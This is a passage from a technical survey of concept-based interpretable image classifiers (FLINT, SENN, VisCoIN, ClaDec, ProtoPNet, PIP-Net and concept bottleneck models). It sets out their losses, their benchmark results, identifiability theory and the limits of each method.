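Here φ̄ is the average of the activations over the batch, ‖φ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the concept values for one input, and η sets the strength of the L1 penalty, which limits how large the concept values grow. For an input that activates one of 25 concepts, with η = 0.5 as on MNIST, raising that concept's value above about 5.3 adds more to the L1 penalty than it removes from the input's entropy.

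Parekh and colleagues also tested whether the entropy terms add anything to an L1 penalty alone. They trained the system on QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches, at several L1 strengths (η), with and without the entropy terms. The entropy terms shortened the average explanation by nearly one concept and lowered output fidelity only slightly, from 92.7% to 91.2% at η = 1 and from 91.2% to 90.8% at η = 3. Raising the L1 strength to η = 5 reduced output fidelity more, to 84.2% without the entropy terms and 82.9% with them. Removing one concept is useful when a typical explanation has two or three, but the remaining concepts may still be hard to understand.

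### Input reconstruction

The fourth loss penalises the decoder's errors in rebuilding the image:

L_if = Σₓ ‖d(φ(x)) − x‖²

Here d is the decoder. Of the four losses, this one discourages class-exclusive concepts most directly, because knowing that a sketch shows a dog isn't enough to redraw that particular dog. To reduce the error, the concepts have to keep information about how members of the same class differ.

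When Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT without the input reconstruction loss, the explanations remained concise, but the researchers could no longer tell what most of the concepts represented, because the images that activated a concept most strongly didn't share a consistent pattern. With the loss, only a few concepts had this problem. The researchers judged this by eye and acknowledge that the effect of the loss can only be assessed subjectively, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other three losses.

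Reconstruction also can't guarantee that each concept has a clear meaning. A decoder needs the concepts to carry enough information together, however that information is divided among them. If one concept stood for ears and another for legs, replacing them with their sum and their difference would allow an equally good reconstruction, because the decoder could recover the originals. Parekh and colleagues accept that the loss doesn't ensure semantic meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) identifies ambiguous meaning as one of four main weaknesses of concepts learned without labels, along with spurious correlations, inconsistent fidelity and a steep trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

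### Choosing the weights and the schedule

The full training objective is

L = L_pred + βL_of + γL_if + δL_cd

where L_pred is the predictor's usual classification loss. The best weights differed between datasets. The weight on reconstruction, γ, was 0.8 on MNIST and 5 on QuickDraw, while the weight on output fidelity, β, was 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on QuickDraw. Parekh and colleagues raised γ until the reconstruction loss fell by at least half during training. They looked for a β large enough to give output fidelity of around 90% but small enough to avoid class-exclusive concepts. They also kept the entropy terms weak on the deeper networks, because strong ones easily produced class-exclusive concepts there. So the tuning depended on someone recognising a bad dictionary, which the total loss alone would not have revealed.

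FLINT introduces its losses in stages because using them all from the start often led to very poor optimisation. For the first two epochs (passes through the training data), it uses only the prediction and reconstruction losses. It adds output fidelity in the third epoch and the conciseness and diversity terms in the fourth. A likely reason for the poor optimisation is that an untrained predictor's outputs aren't worth imitating, and that pushing for few active concepts too early limits the dictionary before it has learned anything about the images.

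They tested the schedule on CIFAR-10 over 25 epochs, but only with later starting points. Introducing the output fidelity loss anywhere from epoch 3 to epoch 10 made little difference, and output fidelity stayed between 93.1% and 94.2%. Starting at epoch 24 reduced it to 86.3% and lengthened the average explanation from 2.6 concepts to 4.5. The exact timing is evidently not critical, as long as the losses have time to take effect.

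Output fidelity also depends on the size of the dictionary. On QuickDraw, which has ten classes in this experiment, it was 19.5% with four concepts, 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. On MNIST, four concepts gave 87.4%, but each concept was used for so many digits that its visualisations mixed many patterns together. Parekh and colleagues recommend the smallest dictionary beyond which output fidelity stops rising quickly, because the user has to understand every additional concept.

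### Accuracy and output fidelity

Adding the interpreter hardly affected the predictor's accuracy. The table compares the same classifier trained alone, the two FLINT networks, and SENN. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Accuracy (%) | Classifier alone | FLINT predictor | FLINT interpreter | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
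| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 |

Comparing FLINT with the plain classifier is more informative than comparing it with SENN, because FLINT and the plain classifier have the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, SENN used an older type of network than FLINT, which may partly explain why it scored nearly seven points lower. FLINT also trained faster, taking 1,548 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with SENN's 10,210, mainly because it has no penalty on slopes.

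Parekh and colleagues compared the interpreter's output fidelity with that of LIME and VIBI, a method that trains a second model to imitate a classifier using selected patches of the image. They also applied FLINT post hoc, by attaching an interpreter to a finished classifier and training it without changing the classifier.

| Output fidelity (%) | LIME | VIBI | FLINT, trained jointly | FLINT, post-hoc |
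|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 67.3 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 65.5 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw | 76.3 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

"A Framework to Learn with Interpretation" calls the comparison with LIME and VIBI unfair, because those methods treat the classifier as a black box while FLINT reads its hidden layers. The later layers already largely separate the classes, so imitating the classifier from them is much easier than from pixels.

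The last two columns are a better test of interpretability by design. Joint training raised output fidelity by four points on CIFAR-10, though the post-hoc version also used a lower β there. It made almost no difference on MNIST and QuickDraw, and the post-hoc interpreter did slightly better on FashionMNIST. Most of FLINT's output fidelity therefore seems to come from access to the hidden layers rather than from training the classifier to be interpretable.

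Output fidelity was lower on datasets with more classes. It was 85.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 80.0% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs with 200 species. For one bird photograph in five, the interpreter explained a different species from the one the predictor chose. The predictor's choice was among the interpreter's top five in 96.7% of cases, and Parekh and colleagues argue that the concepts may still be informative in such cases. They also suggest treating disagreement between the predictor and the interpreter as a warning. On QuickDraw, the interpreter misclassified three apple drawings that the predictor recognised, and all three barely resembled apples.

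### Whether the concepts matter, and whether people recognise them

To check that the interpreter's predictions depend on its concepts, Parekh and colleagues shuffled the concept values within each input, so that one concept could receive another's value. FLINT's accuracy fell by between 74 and 88 percentage points, to about 10% on every dataset, which is chance level for ten classes. SENN's accuracy fell by 0.5 points on MNIST, 0.3 on QuickDraw and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. SENN's coefficients vary with the input, and evidently they can largely determine its predictions by themselves. FLINT's coefficients are fixed, so all the information about an image has to pass through the concept values. The test confirms that FLINT's interpreter depends on its concepts, but a class-exclusive dictionary would pass it just as easily.

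Some learned concepts correspond to recognisable parts. One responds to long sleeves and is relevant to pullovers, coats and shirts, and another responds mainly to the wheels of cars and trucks. Other concepts are visually consistent but don't match a single word. For example, a QuickDraw concept responds to similar strokes in dogs and lions, although they form the dog's ears and mouth and the lion's mane.

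Parekh and colleagues asked 20 people to judge ten QuickDraw concepts. For each concept, they saw the three images from each relevant class that activated it most, along with versions altered to exaggerate what the concept detected. They then said whether a written description fitted the exaggerated patterns. Four of the ten descriptions were deliberately wrong.

| Response | Correct descriptions | Wrong descriptions |
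|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 77.5% | 8.8% |
| Didn't know | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Disagreed | 12.5% | 83.7% |

Including wrong descriptions made the survey a better test than asking whether the pictures looked meaningful, because it would have exposed people who agreed with everything. However, the researchers selected the concepts and wrote the descriptions, and at least 16 of the participants had a master's degree or higher in a field such as computer science or statistics. Participants only had to recognise a suitable description, which is easier than working out what a concept means, and they weren't asked to use the concepts to predict what the model would do.

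### The interpreter explains itself, not necessarily the predictor

The main objection to FLINT is that its explanation and prediction come from different networks. The two networks share hidden layers, but each has its own final part. On CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, the interpreter takes its input from two layers that come before the predictor's last block of layers, so the explanation leaves out that block's computation.

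Suppose the shared layers detect both wheels and road. The interpreter might recognise cars by their wheels while the predictor relies on the road. If every car in the test set is on a road, output fidelity is 100%, but the explanation is still wrong about the predictor. Only a car on grass would expose the difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides evidence that such mismatches occur between language models. It examined open models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that agreement in predictions didn't imply agreement about which parts of the input mattered. FLINT's two networks are more closely related than two separate language models, so the problem may be smaller, but output fidelity can't measure its size.

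Having the interpreter read a later layer would leave less of the predictor unexplained, and it also improves output fidelity. On QuickDraw, fidelity was 78.0% when the interpreter read only the 9th convolutional layer and 96.0% when it read only the 16th. But when Parekh and colleagues tried the output of the last block, the concepts became class-exclusive. Concepts can more easily repeat the predictor's decision when the interpreter reads a layer closer to that decision.

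Parekh and colleagues concede that FLINT can't guarantee complete faithfulness, but say that anyone who considers it essential can use the interpreter to make the final prediction. The original predictor then only supplies hidden layers, and the concepts and weights in the explanation produce the answer. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, agree that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for a faithfulness check, but warn that such models often predict less accurately. For FLINT, accuracy fell by half a point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on FashionMNIST.

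This reply settles the question only for the last step. The weighted sum of concepts then exactly describes how the model gets from concepts to a class, but a deep network still computes the concepts. If a concept that looks like "wheels" also responds to road, the deployed interpreter has the same flaw as the predictor in the earlier example.

FLINT's three researchers later adopted this arrangement too. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) presents VisCoIN, which predicts from concepts computed on top of a fixed classifier and uses an image generator to make the concepts visible. The paper also retests FLINT's interpreter on larger images, again with a fixed classifier. The interpreter's accuracy was 77.2% on CUB-200, compared with 80.56% for the classifier itself, and 75.95% on a set of car photographs,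 compared with 82.28%. VisCoIN narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 79.44% and 79.89%.

They also tested whether high-relevance concepts carry information that matters to the prediction. They set those concepts to zero, rebuilt the image with the decoder, and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell compared with an unaltered reconstruction. With a relevance threshold of 0.1, FLINT's median drop was 0.254 on photographs of faces, but only 0.004 on birds and 0.001 on cars, the two harder tasks. Even removing randomly chosen concepts from VisCoIN gave drops of about 0.03 on all three datasets.

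The result is less damaging than it looks. FLINT's decoder produces poor images of birds and cars, and if the interpreter no longer recognises the bird in a reconstruction, the bird's probability is already low and deleting concepts can't lower it much. Kumar and Ahuja criticise concept-deletion tests in general, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered representation may be unlike any the model was trained on, which may make the model's response meaningless. They were writing about post-hoc explanations, but both problems arise here too. FLINT's concepts may be irrelevant on large images, or its decoder may be too weak for the test to show whether they are relevant.

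VisCoIN keeps the output fidelity and reconstruction losses but replaces both entropy terms. It uses an L1 penalty for sparsity, although entropy worked better in the FLINT experiments, and an orthogonality loss for diversity. The orthogonality loss pushes the weights that compute different concepts to be perpendicular. This discourages duplicate concepts but, unlike FLINT's diversity term, doesn't directly encourage the use of every concept.

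## Giving learned concepts a visible meaning without labels: reconstruction, generators and prototypes

FLINT's losses encourage concepts that are few, varied and informative, but its researchers still had to look at pictures to find out what each concept stood for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted SENN's learned concepts to keep the relevant information about the input, to be few and non-overlapping for each input, and to have a meaning that a person grasps immediately. SENN's training likewise encourages the first two properties but not the third, which they call grounding.

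When SENN learns its own concepts, it minimises

L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h(x, x̂)

Here L_y is the prediction loss and L_θ is the gradient penalty. L_h, weighted by ξ, penalises the difference between the image x and x̂, which a decoder rebuilds from the concept values. Sparsity keeps the number of active concepts low. After training, SENN grounds each concept by showing the few training images that give it the highest values. On MNIST, the images for one concept were mostly 7s, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took it to stand for diagonal strokes. But the images would look much the same if the concept detected the horizontal bar, or 7s in general. Showing examples also assumes that the concept tracks one thing, which reconstruction does not ensure.

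### Why reconstruction leaves the concepts undetermined

Suppose a set of images shows one object, and only its position and the lighting vary, independently of each other. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One network learns position, z₁, and lighting, z₂, as its two concepts. Another learns u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are z₁ and z₂ rotated by 45 degrees.

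| Scene | Position and lighting (z₁, z₂) | Rotated concepts (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Object one unit to the right | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Lighting one unit brighter | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Both changes | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The second network's decoder can recover the position as (u − v)/√2 and the lighting as (u + v)/√2, so both networks rebuild every image equally well. A loss that rewards statistically independent concepts can't distinguish the networks either, because u and v, like position and lighting, are independent and normal with variance 1. The same holds for a rotation by any other angle. But the rotated concepts are much harder to use. *DSReg* (2026), using the same example, points out that a controller allowed to change only one such concept can't move the object without changing the light.

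Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. If data come from two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors have the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one. The images alone therefore can't determine which set produced them. The result holds even for factors that don't follow a bell curve, such as ones spread evenly over a range, because one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate the factors together, and then squeeze each new factor back into an even spread.

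The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible dataset. Real images may have structure that a method can exploit, but Locatello and colleagues conclude that exploiting it requires assumptions about both the model and the data. They also tested existing methods in practice by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which encode each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. They compared six losses meant to separate the factors, training with each loss at six strengths and from 50 random starting points, on seven datasets whose true factors they knew.

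The choice of loss explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The loss and its strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Neither reconstruction error nor the other scores that need no labels reliably identified the good runs. Settings that had worked best on a different dataset, by a different measure, matched or beat randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials.

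The losses act on values sampled from each image's distribution, and they reduced the correlations among those values. But researchers normally use the mean of the distribution as the representation, and with most of the losses, the means became more correlated as the loss got stronger.

### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

Unlike these autoencoders, SENN and FLINT train on class labels and favour sparse concepts, which helps. Whether it helps enough depends on whether the concepts are identifiable. A set of concepts is identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well contains the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

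Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use one general theorem to derive several known conditions for recovering concepts without labels. If the concepts are independent and combine linearly to produce the data, it is enough that at most one of them follows a normal distribution. Suppose position and lighting are each spread evenly over a range, so that a plot of all the scenes fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which v must be close to zero whenever u is at its extreme. The rotated concepts u and v are therefore not independent, and a loss can detect that. This depends on linearity, because the stretching and squeezing in the earlier construction would hide the rotation again.

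Sparsity can also determine which concepts are learned. In the first row of the table, the absolute values sum to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after, so an L1 penalty favors the unrotated concepts. In the last row they sum to 2 before and 1.41 after, so the penalty favors the rotated ones. Sparsity therefore tends to separate factors that usually appear alone and merge factors that usually appear together, such as wheels and road. Squires and Ravikumar's formal guarantee requires a strict limit of s active concepts per input and linear mixing in which no set of 2s concepts is redundant. It doesn't cover FLINT, which only encourages sparsity and has a deep network as its decoder. Squires and Ravikumar add that sparse autoencoders, which are used to find concepts inside trained networks, can produce very different concepts from the same data when only the random starting point changes.

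*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses class labels to separate concepts. It assumes that each class has some concepts and not others, and that concepts are independent within each class. For example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes is enough to separate "shell" from all the shark's concepts, provided the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires another class that has only one of them. The theorem doesn't need a linear decoder or concept labels, and it still applies to some concepts when others don't meet its conditions.

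Another option is to constrain the decoder so that each concept changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others. Suppose one unit of position changes the image by (2, 0) and one unit of lighting changes it by (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular. The rotated concepts change the image by (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which are not perpendicular, so the constraint rules them out. If both effects had the same size, however, the rotated directions would stay perpendicular and the constraint would not rule them out. *From Core to Detail* (2026) takes this approach but adds the constraint as a loss instead of enforcing it strictly, because it trades off against how accurately the model generates data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) combines an orthogonality condition with independent factors, at most one of which is normally distributed. DSReg keeps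 normally distributed factors and instead uses the pattern of dependencies among them, which a rotation would disturb.

Each result shows that unique concepts can be learned under certain conditions, but it is hard to check whether a set of photographs meets them. Even when the conditions are met, people may not recognise a concept that is unique. From Core to Detail distinguishes learning the true factors from learning the same factors each time. A concept that is learned each time is worth studying, but there may be no word for it.

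*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that learned concepts can be matched to human ones after training only if the two sets differ in nothing but order or scale. For example, a table of swaps can correct a digit-reading network that has only swapped the digits' names, so that every 4 comes out as 8, but it can't correct one that outputs 6 for two different digits.

### Drawing a concept with a pretrained generator

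SENN's example images show where a concept is strong but don't isolate what it responds to. FLINT alters an image step by step to raise the concept's value, but on large photographs this produces repeated, unnatural patterns. In VisCoIN, FLINT's successor, Parekh and colleagues also train for what they call viewability, the system's ability to rebuild a high-quality image from the concepts.

VisCoIN generates its images with StyleGAN2-ADA, a network already trained to produce realistic images of faces, birds or cars. A small added network, the concept translator, turns concept values into the generator's internal code. The reader multiplies one concept's value by up to four, keeps the others fixed, and compares the images before and after. For example, raising one concept in an image of a bronzed cowbird enlarges the bird's red eye.

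Training updates the concepts, the translator and the interpreter g, while the classifier f and the generator stay fixed. The training loss is the sum of the following terms, where x̃ is the reconstructed image.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| α × cross-entropy between g(x) and f(x) | The interpreter disagreeing with the classifier |
| Squared and absolute pixel differences | Errors in rebuilding the image |
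| β × LPIPS(x̃, x) | Differences in how a pretrained vision network represents the two images, a stand-in for visible differences |
| γ × cross-entropy between f(x̃) and f(x) | The classifier treating the rebuilt image differently from the original |
| δ × sum of the concept values | Too many active concepts |
| Orthogonality loss | Concepts that duplicate each other |
| Squared distance from the generator's average code | Codes for which the generator draws badly |

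Parekh and colleagues compared VisCoIN's rebuilt images and concepts with FLINT's. In the next table, FID compares the whole collection of rebuilt images with the real ones. Lower is better in the first three columns. To measure consistency, they generated one group of images with a concept's value set very high and another with it set to zero, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the groups apart. Guessing would score 50%.

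| | Pixel error | LPIPS | FID | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, FLINT | 0.051 | 0.533 | 30.45 | 82.6% |
| Faces, VisCoIN | 0.094 | 0.405 | 8.55 | 85.5% |
| Birds, FLINT | 0.113 | 0.712 | 53.16 | 72.6% |
| Birds, VisCoIN | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 | 85.0% |
| Cars, FLINT | 0.121 | 0.697 | 64.16 | 70.0% |
| Cars, VisCoIN | 0.179 | 0.488 | 6.77 | 82.7% |

VisCoIN's images look more like the originals than FLINT's do, even though FLINT's have the lower pixel error. FID scores are weak evidence about the concepts, because a generator trained on birds will produce birdlike images almost regardless of its input. When Parekh and colleagues cut the number of concepts on the bird data from 256 to 64, the images became more realistic (FID improved to 6.3) but less like the originals (LPIPS worsened to 0.624).

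Consistency is better evidence, but a concept can consistently change two things at once. With a different generator, ProgressiveGAN, consistency on faces rose to 93.8%, yet one concept changed both the smile and the hair length. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that VisCoIN can't guarantee that its concepts match human ones, but argue, reasonably, that its pictures make a mismatch easier to notice.

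Making concepts viewable has other drawbacks. At a relevance threshold of 0.2, VisCoIN needed an average of 27.1 concepts to describe a bird species, compared with 10.2 for FLINT. The concept values also don't carry quite enough information for a good picture, so VisCoIN computes a second, unconstrained set of numbers that controls 5 of the 14 parts of the generator's code. These extra numbers aren't essential, since LPIPS on birds rose only from 0.545 to 0.584 without them, but they add information to the rebuilt image that is missing from the explanation.

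### A picture true to the photograph or to the classifier

VisCoIN's largest measured gain was in the concept-deletion test, where FLINT had scored close to zero on birds and cars. At the same relevance threshold, VisCoIN's median drop in the class's probability was 0.251 on birds and 0.161 on cars. FLINT's weak decoder accounts for part of the gap. The interpreter recognised the species in 58% of VisCoIN's rebuilt bird images but only 4.5% of FLINT's.

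The generator alone doesn't explain the gain. Parekh and colleagues also varied γ, the weight on keeping the classifier's answer the same, and measured the drop on birds at a threshold of 0.2.

| γ | Drop in probability | Pixel error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.192 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.634 |

With γ set to zero, VisCoIN has the same generator but scores no better than FLINT, whose drop at this threshold was 0.002. The improvement therefore depends on the loss that γ weights, which trains the rebuilt images to keep their class and is close to what the test measures. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a high γ may make the system generate spurious features that preserve the classifier's output but make the rebuilt image less like the original.

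Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, studied the same trade-off in a simpler setting. Their method, ClaDec, is post-hoc. It takes a finished classifier and trains a decoder to rebuild images from one of its layers. The decoder's loss is

(1 − α) × reconstruction error + α × the classifier's error on the rebuilt image

They trained a new classifier on the rebuilt images alone to check how much useful information those images keep. The results below are for pictures of clothing.

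| α | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

Setting α to 0.9 raises the reconstruction error by about a tenth and gives nearly all of the gain in accuracy. At α = 1 the images no longer look like anything, but a new classifier learns from them just as well, so images can evidently hold all the information a classifier needs and mean nothing to a person. At intermediate values of α, the images move towards a standard type. For example, the handles of handbags, which vary a lot in the originals, become nearly uniform.

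A blurred handle might, however, come from a weak decoder rather than the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture only to rebuild images, and attribute a change to the classifier only if the reference doesn't also make it. For the handbags, the reference kept the shades of grey but ClaDec lost them, so the classifier probably doesn't rely on exact shades. VisCoIN has no such reference, which makes it harder to separate what its concepts contribute from what its generator adds.

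The new classifier usually did better on ClaDec's images than on the reference's, even though the reference's were closer to the originals. On CIFAR-100 photographs, it reached 60.2% accuracy with ClaDec's images from the second-to-last of five decoded stages of one classifier, against 53.2% with the reference's. For the last stage, it did worse with ClaDec's images, at 38.9% against 50.8%. An earlier version, *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (2020), found ClaDec's biggest advantage at the last layer, using a smaller network on images of clothing. The result for the last layer seems to depend on the network and the data.

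One of their side experiments shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence of meaning. When they rebuilt images from a classifier with random parameters, the error was 5.4, compared with 6.1 after full training. Random layers happen to preserve a lot of information, and training for classification discards some of it.

They also asked 59 people, most of whom said they didn't know what deep learning was, to compare original clothing pictures with ClaDec's versions. The researchers counted 98% of the 295 answers as describing real differences or similarities, so the pictures are readable. A few people found the rebuilt image easier to recognise than the original, and one could identify a dress only from the rebuilt version. That is a mixed result for an explanation, because a tidy picture of a typical dress hides the ambiguity of the original.

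### Prototypes: pointing to an example

A prototype network compares each new image with stored examples and uses the similarities to compute its prediction. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced PrototypeDL, the network whose nearest prototypes changed under attack in the stability experiments. PrototypeDL encodes an image as a list of numbers, measures the distance from that code to each prototype, and predicts the class from a weighted combination of the distances. The prototypes are points in the same space as the codes, called the latent space, and a decoder turns them into pictures.

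Training minimises the classification error, the reconstruction error and two distances. The first is the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, which keeps prototypes close to real data. The second is the distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype, which keeps every image close to at least one prototype.

Schneider and Vlachos compared these prototypes with ClaDec's images and found that a prototype need not be typical. The handbag prototype had an unusually short handle, and the prototype for 7 contained odd marks. They also noted that a prototype can count towards several classes. A red T-shirt and a black pullover might both support classifying a red pullover, so a reader can't interpret a prototype without its weights.

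Decoding works for small grey pictures but is much harder for photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, which drops the decoder and compares parts of images instead of whole ones. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch. Each prototype is a vector of the same kind and belongs to one class. In the bird dataset, each of the 200 species has ten prototypes. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the photograph and converts the distance into a similarity score. It then adds up the weighted scores for each class.

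Two losses arrange the latent space so that these comparisons are useful:

cluster loss = average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖², where p is a prototype of the right class

separation loss = −(average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖²), where p is a prototype of any other class

In both losses, z ranges over the patches of the image. The cluster loss pulls at least one patch of every sparrow photograph towards a sparrow prototype, and the separation loss pushes all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other birds. If the closest sparrow prototype is at a squared distance of 0.5 and the closest prototype of another bird is at 3, the two losses are 0.5 and −3. Training can lower the first by reducing the distance to the sparrow prototype and the second by increasing the distance to the other bird's prototype.

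At this stage a prototype is still a point in the latent space with no picture attached. ProtoPNet therefore periodically replaces each prototype with the closest patch from any training photograph of its class, a step called projection. Each prototype then has a source image, and the network can display the matching region. A final step adjusts the weights with an L1 penalty on connections between prototypes and other classes, which discourages reasoning of the form "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

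On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was between 76% and 80% accurate, depending on the underlying network. It did slightly better than the two oldest of the six plain networks and up to 3.5 points worse than the others. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave readers three sets of prototypes to examine.

### When the network's similarity is not visible

Projection guarantees that the prototype is a piece of a real photograph, but not that a new patch close to it in the latent space will look like it to a person. Both losses measure distance in the latent space, and the network can arrange that space in any way that separates the classes. The displayed region can mislead too, because in a deep network each vector in the grid also depends on pixels well outside the region it nominally describes.

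Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). They added carefully chosen noise, too faint to see, that made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a part of the image that showed no head. Such noise doesn't occur by accident, but their other test used ordinary JPEG compression, which changed the similarity scores even though it barely alters how a photograph looks. If photographs of some species are more compressed than those of others, a prototype that seems to show a wing may partly represent compression.

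Baniecki and Biecek went further in *Birds Look Like Cars* (2025) by manipulating the networks themselves. They produced networks that classify birds while displaying cars as their prototypes, and others with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the prediction. Someone has to tamper with the training to get these results, so they don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Car prototypes are obviously wrong for a bird classifier, but few readers would have noticed if the prototypes had shown the wrong birds.

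One repair is to describe which visual features each prototype match depends on. In *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues change an image's hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape and measure how much the similarity score falls. They can then add to the explanation that a match depends, for instance, on colour and hardly at all on shape. This helps a reader interpret the match but does not change the latent space.

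*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) trains on two altered copies of every image, for example with different colours or cropping, and requires corresponding patches to get the same prototype. Each patch has a set of probabilities over the prototypes. To compute the loss for a pair of corresponding patches, the method multiplies their probabilities entry by entry, sums the products and takes the negative logarithm. If both copies give a patch the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the sum is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If one copy gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the sum is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also satisfy this loss, so another loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch, much like FLINT's diversity term.

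PIP-Net needs no concept labels, but it still depends on human judgement. Its designers decide which alterations leave a patch looking the same to a person, and a loss trains the network to ignore those alterations. If the designers leave out JPEG compression, that loss doesn't stop a prototype from responding to it.

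## Training concepts on human labels: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from human labels, whereas PIP-Net's designers influence what its prototypes mean only indirectly, by choosing how to alter the images. The model's final answer can depend only on the layer that predicts those labels. A radiologist could see that the model graded a knee as severely arthritic partly because it detected a bone spur. If the spur is actually a flaw in the image, she can delete it from the list of concepts and get a new grade.

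Early models of this kind became less popular because ordinary networks predicted better. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple way to turn almost any deep network into such a model. They resize a hidden layer to have one unit per concept, then add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label.

### Two losses and three ways to train

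The model has two parts. A concept predictor, g, turns the input x into concept scores, and a label predictor, f, turns those scores into the answer. Each training example comes with its true concepts, c, and its true label, y, so training can use two losses:

label loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

concept loss = Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

| Scheme | What the concept predictor learns from | What the label predictor learns from |
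|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept loss | Label loss, with the true concepts as input |
| Sequential | Concept loss | Label loss, with the predicted concepts as input |
| Joint | Label loss + λ × concept loss | Label loss, with the predicted concepts as input |

With independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives predicted ones, which may be wrong. Sequential training lets it adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes. Joint training also lets the label loss change the concept scores, and a smaller λ allows larger changes. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose units have no assigned meaning.

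One test task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The other was to recognise the bird species in CUB-200, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| | Typical error in knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
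| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The 9.3% figure comes from using simple classifiers to read the attributes from the ordinary network after training, which suggests that it is easier to train a network on concepts than to recover them afterwards.

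The bird labels make the task easier than it would be in practice. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got that label. The attributes therefore describe the species instead of the individual photograph. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that a label predictor given all the true attributes identifies every species correctly.

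### Correcting a concept

To intervene on a concept, a person replaces its predicted score with the right value, and the label predictor recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by looking up the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Once all ten were correct, the independent model had the lowest error, as expected, because its label predictor had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

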